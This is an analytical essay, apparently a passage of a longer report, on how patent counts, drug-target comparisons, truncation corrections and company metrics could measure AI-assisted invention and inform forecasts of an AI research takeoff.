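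AI patents and AI-assisted inventions can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a chemical company has engineers who build its own AI models, and it files 30 AI patents a year. It then rents a better model from an AI company, uses it in every project and moves the engineers to other work. The company now files no AI patents, even though it makes many more inventions with the help of AI than before.

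An analyst who wants to measure AI-assisted invention should apply the filters to all patents in a field, such as drugs or alloys, whether or not they mention AI. This gives a cleaner count of invention. To find out whether AI caused any of the growth, the analyst also needs something to compare that growth with.

### Comparing fields by exposure to AI

Comparing patenting before and after the release of a tool such as ChatGPT does not isolate the tool's effect, because wages, interest rates and patent rules change over the same years. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) acknowledges a related problem. All researchers gained access to language models and nobody observed who used them, so a shift after the release does not establish that using the models caused it.

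Exposure-based comparisons get around part of this problem by using differences in how much a tool could help. For patents, the procedure would be:

1. Before looking at recent patents, score each field by the share of its research tasks that the tool can perform.
2. Count patent families in each field, by priority date, for several years before and after the release.
3. Test whether the more exposed fields grew faster after the release, and whether they had already been growing faster before it.

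One way to write the model is:

**expected patents = exp(β × exposure × after + γ × log R&D + field effect + year effect)**

The variable "after" is 1 once the tool is available and 0 before. As in Acharya and colleagues' model, the year effect absorbs common shocks, which here would include a general fall in drafting costs. If β is positive, patents grew faster where the tool could help more.

*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) uses a similar design to study new companies in China. It divides the country into small areas and treats an area as highly exposed if anyone there filed an AI-related patent between 2010 and 2019. It then compares the number of companies founded in each kind of area before and after ChatGPT's release. This measure would work less well in a study of patents, because areas with many AI patents probably also have more patent attorneys and more companies that respond to subsidies.

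The model includes R&D spending because it has risen sharply in some fields that also use a lot of AI. Suppose patents rise 30% in an exposed field and 10% in an unexposed one, a relative gain of 18%. If R&D spending rose 10% in the exposed field and stayed flat in the other, some of that gain came from the extra spending. How much depends on γ, the percentage rise in patents that comes with 1% more R&D. If γ is 1, the gain attributable to other causes is 7%. If γ is 0.12, Danguy and colleagues' long-run estimate, it is 17%.

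There is another reason to estimate the model both with and without R&D. In Kortum and Lerner's growth model, a lasting rise in research productivity leads companies to spend more on research for a while. If AI has the same effect, holding R&D constant gives the gain in patents per dollar but leaves out the patents that come from the extra spending.

Even a perfect adjustment for R&D doesn't separate invention from filing. Nobody observes how many inventions research spending produces before some are patented, so Danguy and colleagues' equation combines average research productivity and average propensity to patent in one constant. They decline to say how much of that constant reflects each. De Rassenfosse (2010) adds that an industry with few patents per unit of R&D in one country is frequently more productive than the same industry in a country with a higher ratio.

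The same difficulty affects β, because fields where AI helps most with inventing may also be fields where it helps most with drafting. A language model can write code and describe it in a patent application. It can draft a chemical patent too, but someone still has to make and test the compound. Software patents could therefore grow faster than chemical ones even if AI had invented nothing.

The best way to tell more invention from more filing is to study a tool that helps people invent but can't write patents, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its predictions became widely available in July 2021, 16 months before ChatGPT was released.

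### Fields where AI should make no difference

An analyst can check an exposure-based result with a *placebo test*, which repeats the analysis where the tool should have no effect. For example, AlphaFold can't help anyone design a door lock, so if patents on locks rose as fast after July 2021 as patents on drugs, something other than AlphaFold was probably responsible.

Locks are also a poor comparison for drugs because the two industries can respond differently to changes in patent rules. Hall reports that US drug applications rose 45% in 1995 and fell 45% in 1996, because drug companies in particular rushed to file before a change in how long patents last. Comparing drugs with locks in those years would have appeared to show a large effect from any research tool released in 1995. A good comparison group needs to respond to patent rules as the exposed group does, so it should ideally come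 from the same industry and even the same companies.

Placebo tests can also assign exposure at random, as *AI as "Co-founder"* does in a version that randomly picks which areas count as highly exposed. If an analyst repeats this a thousand times, the fake effects should centre on zero, and their spread shows how large an effect chance alone can produce. A single draw, like the one in Acharya and colleagues' study of AI adopters, can't show that spread.

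As general-purpose AI spreads, it will get harder to find fields it doesn't affect. If language models make lock designers 10% more productive and drug chemists 30% more productive, comparing the two gives a gain of only 18%. The method then understates the effect of AI, and it would show no effect if AI helped everyone equally.

### A test using drug targets

Drugs are a good field for studying AI-assisted invention because companies patent most of their drug inventions. Most drugs work by binding to a particular protein, called the *target*, and chemists can design them more deliberately if they know the protein's shape. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. When AlphaFold's predicted shapes came out, about 8% of the 570,000 proteins in a leading curated database had a shape determined by experiment.

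Hill and Stein used this gap as a natural experiment. AlphaFold provided a lot of new information about *unsolved* proteins, which had no experimental structure, and little about *solved* ones. To track early drug research, they counted experiments that test whether molecules bind to a protein. They found no shift in drug research, but the margin of error was wide. Their data also came mostly from scientific papers and partly from patents, and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished.

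Patent families could extend their study to inventions that companies considered worth protecting. The test would have four steps:

1. Start with the human proteins that drugs could plausibly target, of which there may be as many as 4,500. Divide them according to whether the protein, or a nearly identical one, had an experimental structure before July 2021.
2. Collect patent families that claim a drug molecule and have a priority date from 2017 onwards. Use a language model to identify each family's target from the description, and have chemists check a random sample from each year and group.
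3. Keep only families that report laboratory measurements of a molecule acting on its target. Count these families, and then count the distinct *compound series* they contain, treating families from one owner with the same core molecule as a single series.
4. Ask a sample of the companies how many months of staff time each series took, from choosing the target to filing, and whether the team used a predicted structure.

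Compound series are important because companies often file several patents on one advance. Danguy and colleagues cite a survey of European patents in which innovations averaged about five patents each. If a company uses AI to split one series into ten families, the number of families rises but the number of series doesn't.

Solved targets are the comparison group. The same companies often work on both kinds of target, use the same attorneys and drafting software, and file at the same offices. Cheaper drafting, higher fees or a new court ruling should therefore affect both groups by about the same percentage, while AlphaFold should mainly affect unsolved targets. The gain is:

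**relative gain = (unsolved after / unsolved before) / (solved after / solved before)**

The test has to compare percentage gains because the groups differ so much in size. Before AlphaFold, solved proteins attracted more than 60 times as much binding research as unsolved ones, so there is no reason to expect both groups to gain the same number of patents. Hill and Stein use a proportional model for the same reason.

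The table shows three hypothetical results, each with the same 40% rise in patent families on unsolved targets.

| Change after July 2021 | Automation | Filing noise | Redirected research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families, unsolved targets | +40% | +40% | +40% |
| Families, solved targets | +10% | +40% | −5% |
| Compound series, unsolved targets | +40% | 0% | +40% |
| Compound series, solved targets | +10% | 0% | −5% |
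| Staff time per series, unsolved targets | −25% | 0% | 0% |
| Staff time per series, solved targets | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If AlphaFold automated part of the work, inventions on unsolved targets should rise by about 27% relative to those on other targets (1.40 / 1.10 ≈ 1.27), and each should take less staff time. This gap should not appear before 2021, and it should remain among international families and granted patents. It should also be larger for teams that used predicted structures.

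If the rise reflects more filing rather than more invention, patent families should grow at the same rate in both groups (a relative gain of zero), and the number of compound series should stay flat. A falling grant rate would strengthen the case that only filing has increased, but a steady rate wouldn't rule it out.

The last column shows why staff time is essential. Companies may have moved chemists from solved targets to unsolved ones, in which case AlphaFold changed what the chemists worked on without doing any of the work for them. Patent records alone can't reliably distinguish this from automation. Hill and Stein's results are a reason for caution, since scientists determined as many protein structures by experiment after AlphaFold as before, often using its predictions as templates.

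The size limit in AlphaFold's public database provides a further check. The predictions Hill and Stein used left out proteins with more than 2,700 amino acids, the small molecules that make up proteins. Patents on unsolved targets above that limit should have increased less than those on unsolved targets below it. Because few drug targets are that large, this check could catch a serious error but not measure the effect precisely.

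A result near zero would be hard to interpret. Other AI tools propose molecules for proteins whose shapes are already known, so AI may also have raised invention in the comparison group. Hill and Stein suggest that the effect could also be delayed because scientists must establish what an unsolved protein does, and whether it matters in disease, before starting a drug project.

The test also needs enough patents on unsolved targets. Suppose the number of compound series on solved targets rises from 6,000 before the release to 6,600 after it, while the number on unsolved targets rises from 300 to 420. The estimated gain is 27%, and if the series are independent, the margin of error runs from about 9% to 48%. If the number on unsolved targets rose from only 30 to 42, the estimate would be the same, but the margin would run from roughly −20% to 100%. An analyst should count the patents on unsolved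 targets before paying chemists to check thousands of descriptions.

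## How late the data arrive and what they can add to a takeoff forecast

Even if there are enough patents on unsolved drug targets, counting them now shows how laboratories worked some time ago. Patent offices normally publish a first filing after about 18 months, so in early December 2026 the newest published ones generally date from early June 2025. Less than a year after June 2025, AI was writing over 80% of Anthropic's approved code. If the latest models have changed how people invent, most of the evidence is still in confidential patent applications.

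### From the laboratory to the public record

Inventors usually file their first application soon after finishing an invention. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2001) point out in *The NBER Patent Citations Data File*, a guide to a widely used database of US patents, that inventors have a strong incentive to apply as soon as they finish. Most of the delay comes after filing. The table follows an American invention first filed in December 2026, assuming that an examiner takes 21 months to respond and 29 months to reach a final decision.

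| Event | Full application filed at once | Provisional filed first |
|---|---|---|
| First filing | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Publication | June 2028 | June 2028 |
| Examiner's first response | September 2028 | September 2029 |
| Final decision | May 2029 | May 2030 |
| Five years of citations after grant | May 2034 | May 2035 |

Both waits start when the full application is filed, because the USPTO does not examine provisional applications. The 21-month figure comes from *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos* (2026), in which Kappos, a former USPTO director, gives an average of 20.8 months for October 2025 to July 2026.

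The 29-month figure is an estimate. *Statement of John A. Squires* (2026) put the average time to a final decision at 26.2 months in January 2025 and 27.9 months in February 2026. By August 2026, the average was 11% above its January 2025 level, according to *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. That would be about 29 months if GAO used the same measure as Squires.

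Many applications take longer than the traditional measure of total waiting time suggests. That measure leaves out applications with a request for continued examination, according to USPTO's *Patents data at a glance*. Applicants usually make these requests to keep arguing after a final rejection, and the number of requests has risen sharply, according to Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests*.

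Average waits can also rise while the queue gets shorter. The USPTO cut its backlog of unexamined applications from about 838,000 in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026, but the average time to a decision went up. Squires attributes the increase to a drive to clear the oldest applications. The office calculates its averages from the applications it has just dealt with, so handling a larger share of old ones raises the average. Suppose examiners respond to 100 applications a month, of which 90 have waited 20 months and 10 have waited 40. The average wait is 22 months. If the mix changes to 80 that have waited 20 months and 20 that have waited 40, the average rises to 24 months, although the examiners are working at the same speed.

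The USPTO wants to cut its backlog to below 599,000 applications, but GAO thinks this is unlikely before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in the 2020 financial year to 7.6% in 2025. The UK has a similar problem on a smaller scale. At the end of March 2026, 4,323 applications there had waited more than 42 months for a first examination report, up from 2,332 a year earlier (Clarke-Williams, 2026, *New UKIPO figures reveal extent of patent examination backlog*). The UK office blames rising applications and trouble with its new digital service.

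AI might shorten these waits. Graham (2026), in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, reports that the acting commissioner for patents, Barry Schindler, thinks AI agents could cut the review process to one year. Forecasters would then get their data sooner, but grants would surge during the transition. Suppose companies file at a constant rate and the USPTO cuts the wait from 28 months to 12 over two years. In those 24 months it would have to decide 40 months' worth of applications, so decisions would run 67% above their normal level. Grants would rise by about as much and then fall back, with no change in the rate of invention.

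### Truncation and the usual corrections

Analysts usually date patents by application rather than by grant, so that changes in examiners' speed don't affect the counts. For example, US grants rose by almost a third between 1997 and 1998, while Hall and colleagues' series, which is dated by application, is smoother.

Counting patents by application date undercounts recent years, a problem called truncation, because many recent applications are still waiting for a decision. *The Use and Misuse of Patent Data* (Lerner and Seru, 2017) shows that applications kept rising after 2001, although patents in a later version of the same database, which ended in 2006, appeared to peak with applications from 2001 and then collapse.

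The safest response is to drop the most recent years. In the early 1990s the average wait was 1.8 years, and the USPTO granted about 95% of successful applications within three years. Hall and colleagues therefore recommended leaving out at least the last three years. The average wait is now 29 months, so three years is probably too short. Success rates also lag. Crouch (2026) notes in *The Real-Time View* that an application filed in 2020 takes two to four years to resolve, so the success rate for that year's applications reflects examiners' decisions in roughly 2022 to 2024.

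Analysts who can't wait scale up the recent figures instead:

**estimated patents = patents granted so far / share of earlier patents granted in the same time**

Suppose the USPTO has granted 8,500 patents on applications from two years ago, and in the past it granted 85% of eventual patents within two years. The estimated eventual total is 8,500 / 0.85 = 10,000. Then suppose a backlog builds up, and the office grants only 60% within two years. An analyst who sees 6,000 patents and still divides by 0.85 gets about 7,100, and reports a 29% fall in patenting even though the eventual total is still 10,000.

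Counting published applications removes the wait for a grant, but the latest 18 months are still missing. Lapsed provisional applications are missing permanently, and Lerner and Seru note in an appendix that the major databases don't record provisionals at all. This omission could matter if AI drafting leads more companies to file a provisional first. Their full applications would arrive up to a year later than before, so a count of full applications would dip and then recover.

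Truncation affects citation counts even more, because later inventors must first cite the patent and their own patents must then appear. By the end of 2006, patents applied for between 1992 and 2006 had on average a third as many citations as those from 1975 to 1991. Analysts can divide a patent's count by the average for the same year and field. They can also estimate how citation rates depend on the field and the years of the cited and citing patents, and adjust the count accordingly.

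### Why the corrections fail when filing is changing

Lerner and Seru tested these corrections against later data. For each listed company, they compared the patents recorded by the end of 2006 with those the USPTO had granted by 2012 on applications from the same years. The corrections narrowed the gap but left several thousand patents unaccounted for. The largest errors were in computing and electronics, where patenting had grown very rapidly. In some other fields the corrections overshot, producing totals higher than the number of patents the USPTO had granted by 2012.

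A correction based on an average across fields can underestimate patenting in fields where examination is slow and overestimate it where examination is fast. Suppose software and chemistry companies will each end up with 10,000 patents from this year's applications. So far the office has granted 4,000 in software, where examination is slow, and 6,000 in chemistry. An analyst who assumes that half of all patents have been granted will estimate 8,000 for software and 12,000 for chemistry, so chemistry will wrongly appear to be 50% ahead. Correcting each field separately would help, but only if each field's delays stayed the same from year to year.

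Lerner and Seru found that, even after correction, more patents were missing at large companies and at those with a lot of cash or high research spending relative to sales. Companies that adopted AI early were much larger than those that did not, so a study using very recent patents could make adopters look less inventive than they are. Acharya and colleagues reduced this risk by ending their sample in 2021.

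Patent studies can mislead even when their data are complete. Lerner and Seru also studied how US bank deregulation affected citations per patent, using data that ended more than a decade before their database did. Over the whole period, deregulation seemed to increase citations. When they split the sample, the effect was strongly positive for states that deregulated before 1985 and negative by almost as much for the rest. They suspect that the later boom in patenting and a different mix of companies explain much of the difference. A study that pools patents from before and after the arrival of AI drafting could go wrong in the same way.

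AI could disrupt several of the patterns behind these corrections at once. Weak AI-drafted applications may fail more often, examiners with AI tools may decide faster, and both changes may reach software before chemistry. In the published version of their study, Lerner and Seru (2022) suggest machine learning as a further remedy. Machine learning could handle more complicated patterns than a simple average, but a model trained on delays from 2020 would make mistakes if examiners worked at a different speed in 2028.

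### What patents lead

Data this old can still give early warning of some things. Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio treat patents as a leading indicator of the skills employers will need, because companies apply for them before a technology is widely adopted. But their own data show that patents can also lag behind adoption. Their paper was published in January 2026 and uses data that end in November 2023. Only 122 of the 65,852 AI-related applications they counted for 2023 mentioned large language models, although by that November ChatGPT had been available for a year and people in many occupations were already using it.

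There is better evidence that patents lead productivity. *Patent-Based News Shocks* (Cascaldi-Garcia and Vukotić, 2022) used share-price reactions to patent grants to measure good news about future technology. Productivity across the economy did not respond to this news in the short run, but it was permanently higher after about five years. *Patents, News, and Business Cycles* (Miranda-Agrippino, Hacıoğlu Hoke and Bluwstein, 2020) found a similar result using patent applications, after removing the part that economic forecasts could explain. Unexpected increases in applications came before lasting gains in productivity, though they explained only a modest share of the economy's ups and downs.

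The five-year lead is an average from decades in which people had to turn each invention into a product, build the equipment and train the staff. If AI speeds up those steps, the lead will shrink. These studies don't cover who or what made the inventions, so they support using patents to forecast growth but not to detect automation.

Patents may also help predict how fast a particular technology will improve. In *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (2021), Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee sorted nearly all US patents into 1,757 technologies. Earlier work on about 30 technologies with known rates of improvement had found that patents in the faster-improving ones were more central, meaning that more of the citation chains from older to newer patents ran through them. Singh and his co-authors used this relationship to estimate rates for the rest.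 The estimates ranged from about 2% a year to more than 200%, and most of the fastest-improving technologies were in software.

A takeoff forecaster could use these estimates as a baseline for how quickly batteries or robots improve without much help from AI. They would be less useful for detecting a change from that baseline, because the method estimates a steady long-run rate. If a battery technology that had improved by 10% a year began to improve by 30%, most of its patents would still date from the slower period, and the estimate would probably take years to reflect the change.

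How much warning a published application gives depends on how soon people use the invention:

**warning time = time from first filing to use − 18 months**

Patent applications are usually published 18 months after filing, so a drug that reaches patients ten years after its first filing can be seen in the data eight and a half years early. OpenAI filed for Canvas three days before launch, so on that schedule the application would appear about 18 months after the product. Patents are even less useful for spotting a new training method, because an AI company can use it the day it works and may never patent it. Patent data can therefore show inventions years before they affect the wider economy, but they lag behind work in the laboratories where a takeoff would begin.

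### How much warning a takeoff would leave

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The group judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its main evidence was an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one AI company. If the forecast is right, such AI will exist before patent offices publish the applications that companies are filing this month.

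The value of patent data depends heavily on how long a takeoff lasts. In the table's scenario, a takeoff begins in January 2027 and companies file full applications immediately.

| Evidence | Available | One-year takeoff | Five-year takeoff | Fifteen-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applications published | July 2028 | 6 months after it ends | 30% through | 10% through |
| All applications from 2027 published | Mid-2029 | 18 months after it ends | 50% through | 17% through |
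| Average wait for a decision on them over | Mid-2030 | More than 2 years after it ends | 68% through | 23% through |
| Five years of citations | Mid-2035 | More than 7 years after it ends | More than 3 years after it ends | 56% through |

If a takeoff lasted one year, patents would be useful only for studying it afterward. The lack of a surge in published applications would not be evidence against such a takeoff, because the relevant applications would still be confidential.

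Halfway through a five-year takeoff, analysts would have one year of applications, which is not enough to rule out a filing drive like SoftBank's or a rush to beat a deadline. By the time they had two years of applications, the takeoff would be 70% complete. Patent data could still help governments work out which industries AI had reached, but the data would come too late for decisions about the early stages.

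Patents would be more informative in a fifteen-year takeoff, when warnings are less urgent, because there would be much more time to study them. By the end of 2031, a third of the way through, analysts would have three and a half years of applications. They could run a comparison like the drug-target test, survey the inventors, and repeat the work with another year's data before most of the change had happened.

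AI's share of R&D work can grow faster than patent data arrive. At Anthropic, the share of R&D work led by AI rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Patent offices will normally publish applications first filed in March 2026 in September 2027, and those first filed in August 2026 in February 2028. A monthly patent series would eventually cover the whole change, but even the March data would arrive more than a year after the change ended.

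### How far a surge should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25:

**new odds = old odds × chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false**

This example uses illustrative numbers and starts from a 20% probability that AI has automated a substantial part of drug invention.

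| Evidence | Chance with automation | Chance without automation | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total drug applications rise 25% | 70% | 60% | 1.17 | 23% |
| They don't | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 16% |
| Drug-target test shows a clear gain | 50% | 10% | 5 | 56% |
| It doesn't | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 12% |

The raw surge barely changes the probability because cheaper drafting, company strategy or a new court ruling could easily cause one without automation. If automation is real, the filtered result is less likely to appear than the raw surge, since the test could miss it. But it is also much less likely to appear without automation, so a positive result raises the probability from 20% to 56%.

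The 10% is the most important number in the table, and analysts can estimate it with placebo tests. If they repeat the analysis on a thousand random divisions of drug targets and find an equally large gain in 100 of them, chance alone would produce that result about 10% of the time. They should raise the figure to allow for other causes, such as companies moving chemists from one kind of target to another. If it rose to 25%, the ratio would fall from 5 to 2 and the new probability would be only 33%.

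A forecaster who wants to know about takeoff has to take another step. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that AI will do most AI research by 2030. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI has already automated much of drug invention if that forecast is right, and a 10% chance if it is wrong. These numbers fit the 20% starting point above (0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%). If patents tell her about AI research only through what they show about drugs, the chance of a positive drug-target result is:

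- if the forecast is right: 0.35 × 50% + 0.65 × 10% = 24%
- if the forecast is wrong: 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 10% = 14%

The ratio is 24 / 14, or about 1.7, so her forecast rises from 40% to 53%. By the same calculation, the raw surge would raise it from 40% to only 41%. If she thought drug automation equally likely with or without a takeoff, even perfect proof of it would leave her forecast at 40%.

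She should not treat the raw surge and the filtered result as independent evidence, because both may come from the same applications. The evidence is also less useful when it arrives late. If other signs have already raised her probability to 95% by 2029, the positive drug-target result would raise it only to 97%.

### Faster signs of automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and the consequences. None of them uses patents. Most would rely on internal company data, and several would be available much sooner than patent data.

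| Metric | What companies would record | Ease of collection, according to Chan and colleagues | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | How much researchers think AI speeds up each task | High | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research tasks and on directing or checking AI | Moderate | Time is a poor guide to output |
| Capital share | Computing as a share of R&D spending | High | Chip prices and bigger training runs also affect it |
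| Use of computing | Share used to run AI inside the company | Moderate to high | Companies may classify uses differently |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of AI researchers | Moderate to high | Hiring depends on funding and strategy |

The time records come closest to showing automation as it happens. Software would sort researchers' screen activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. Chan and colleagues would count a shift in hours from writing code to directing AI systems as strong evidence of automation. The software would miss time spent thinking away from the desk, and staff may object to being watched.

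Surveys are easier to run. A company could ask its researchers every month how many hours AI saves them, or how far it could replace a newly hired junior colleague. The answers would need checking against something more objective. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. The tools were much weaker than today's, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

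The capital share is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because it can rise without any automation. Suppose a laboratory spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 75%. If AI systems costing $500 million a year replace $1 billion of staff, the share rises to 87%. If nothing is automated but the cost of computing doubles, it rises to 86%. Records of what the computing was used for would help distinguish the two cases.

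Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, since they measure automation that has already happened. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make the same criticism and add that it is unclear what value of any metric should count as too risky. But data from a monthly survey could be a few weeks out of date, while data from most patents are at least 18 months out of date.

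A more serious problem is that progress may not rise in step with automation. AI could do nearly all of the research while people still choose its direction, and progress might then speed up only modestly. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically but hardly change automation metrics. Patents wouldn't help, because they don't record which tasks people still do.

Some AI companies have begun to publish figures on AI's role in their own R&D. Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI has released data on how fast its researchers run experiments and how often they have to step in when AI works on tasks of different lengths. In Anthropic's figures, AI was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the R&D work by August 2026. But the companies choose what to release, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation if they fear government intervention.

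### What patents can add

Patents cover many industries that these metrics leave out. Patents on alloys, drugs or farm machinery might show whether AI helps people invent in those fields, which a survey at OpenAI can't show. This matters for forecasting how quickly AI's effects will spread beyond software, and for forecasting the slower kind of takeoff, in which machines also have to automate chipmaking and construction.

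Patents also provide a long baseline, because the United States has granted them continuously since the late eighteenth century. An analyst can look at the decades before modern AI, see how often patenting in a field jumped by 30%, and use that to judge how surprising such a jump is today. Most of the company metrics have no comparable history. A laboratory that began tracking its researchers' time in 2026 would have no record of how they worked before coding assistants.

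Outsiders can check patent data without a company's permission. If two groups disagree about whether AI increased drug invention in 2025, both can download the same applications and test each other's methods. Researchers can also reanalyze old patents with better tools, as economists have done using language models. A company's private survey from 2026 will be much harder to re-examine in 2036 unless the company publishes the answers in detail.

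These strengths make patents better for testing the assumptions behind forecasts than for warning that a takeoff has begun. Suppose a forecaster's model assumes that AI raised research productivity in chemistry by 30% between 2023 and 2025. By 2028, analysts could check that assumption against filtered patent counts, research spending and a survey of inventors. If their best estimate of the increase was 5%, the forecaster would have reason to expect slower progress in physical technology, even if AI research had sped up as predicted.

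Patent offices could also release data sooner without revealing anyone's invention. Each month, they could publish counts of that month's first filings, including provisionals, by field and type of applicant. The USPTO has used AI to help classify patents since 2021, so it might be able to sort new applications automatically. Because the text would stay confidential, analysts couldn't tell from the counts whether people were inventing more or only filing more. But they could see within weeks that filings in a field had changed, and ask a sample of its inventors why, long before the applications became public.
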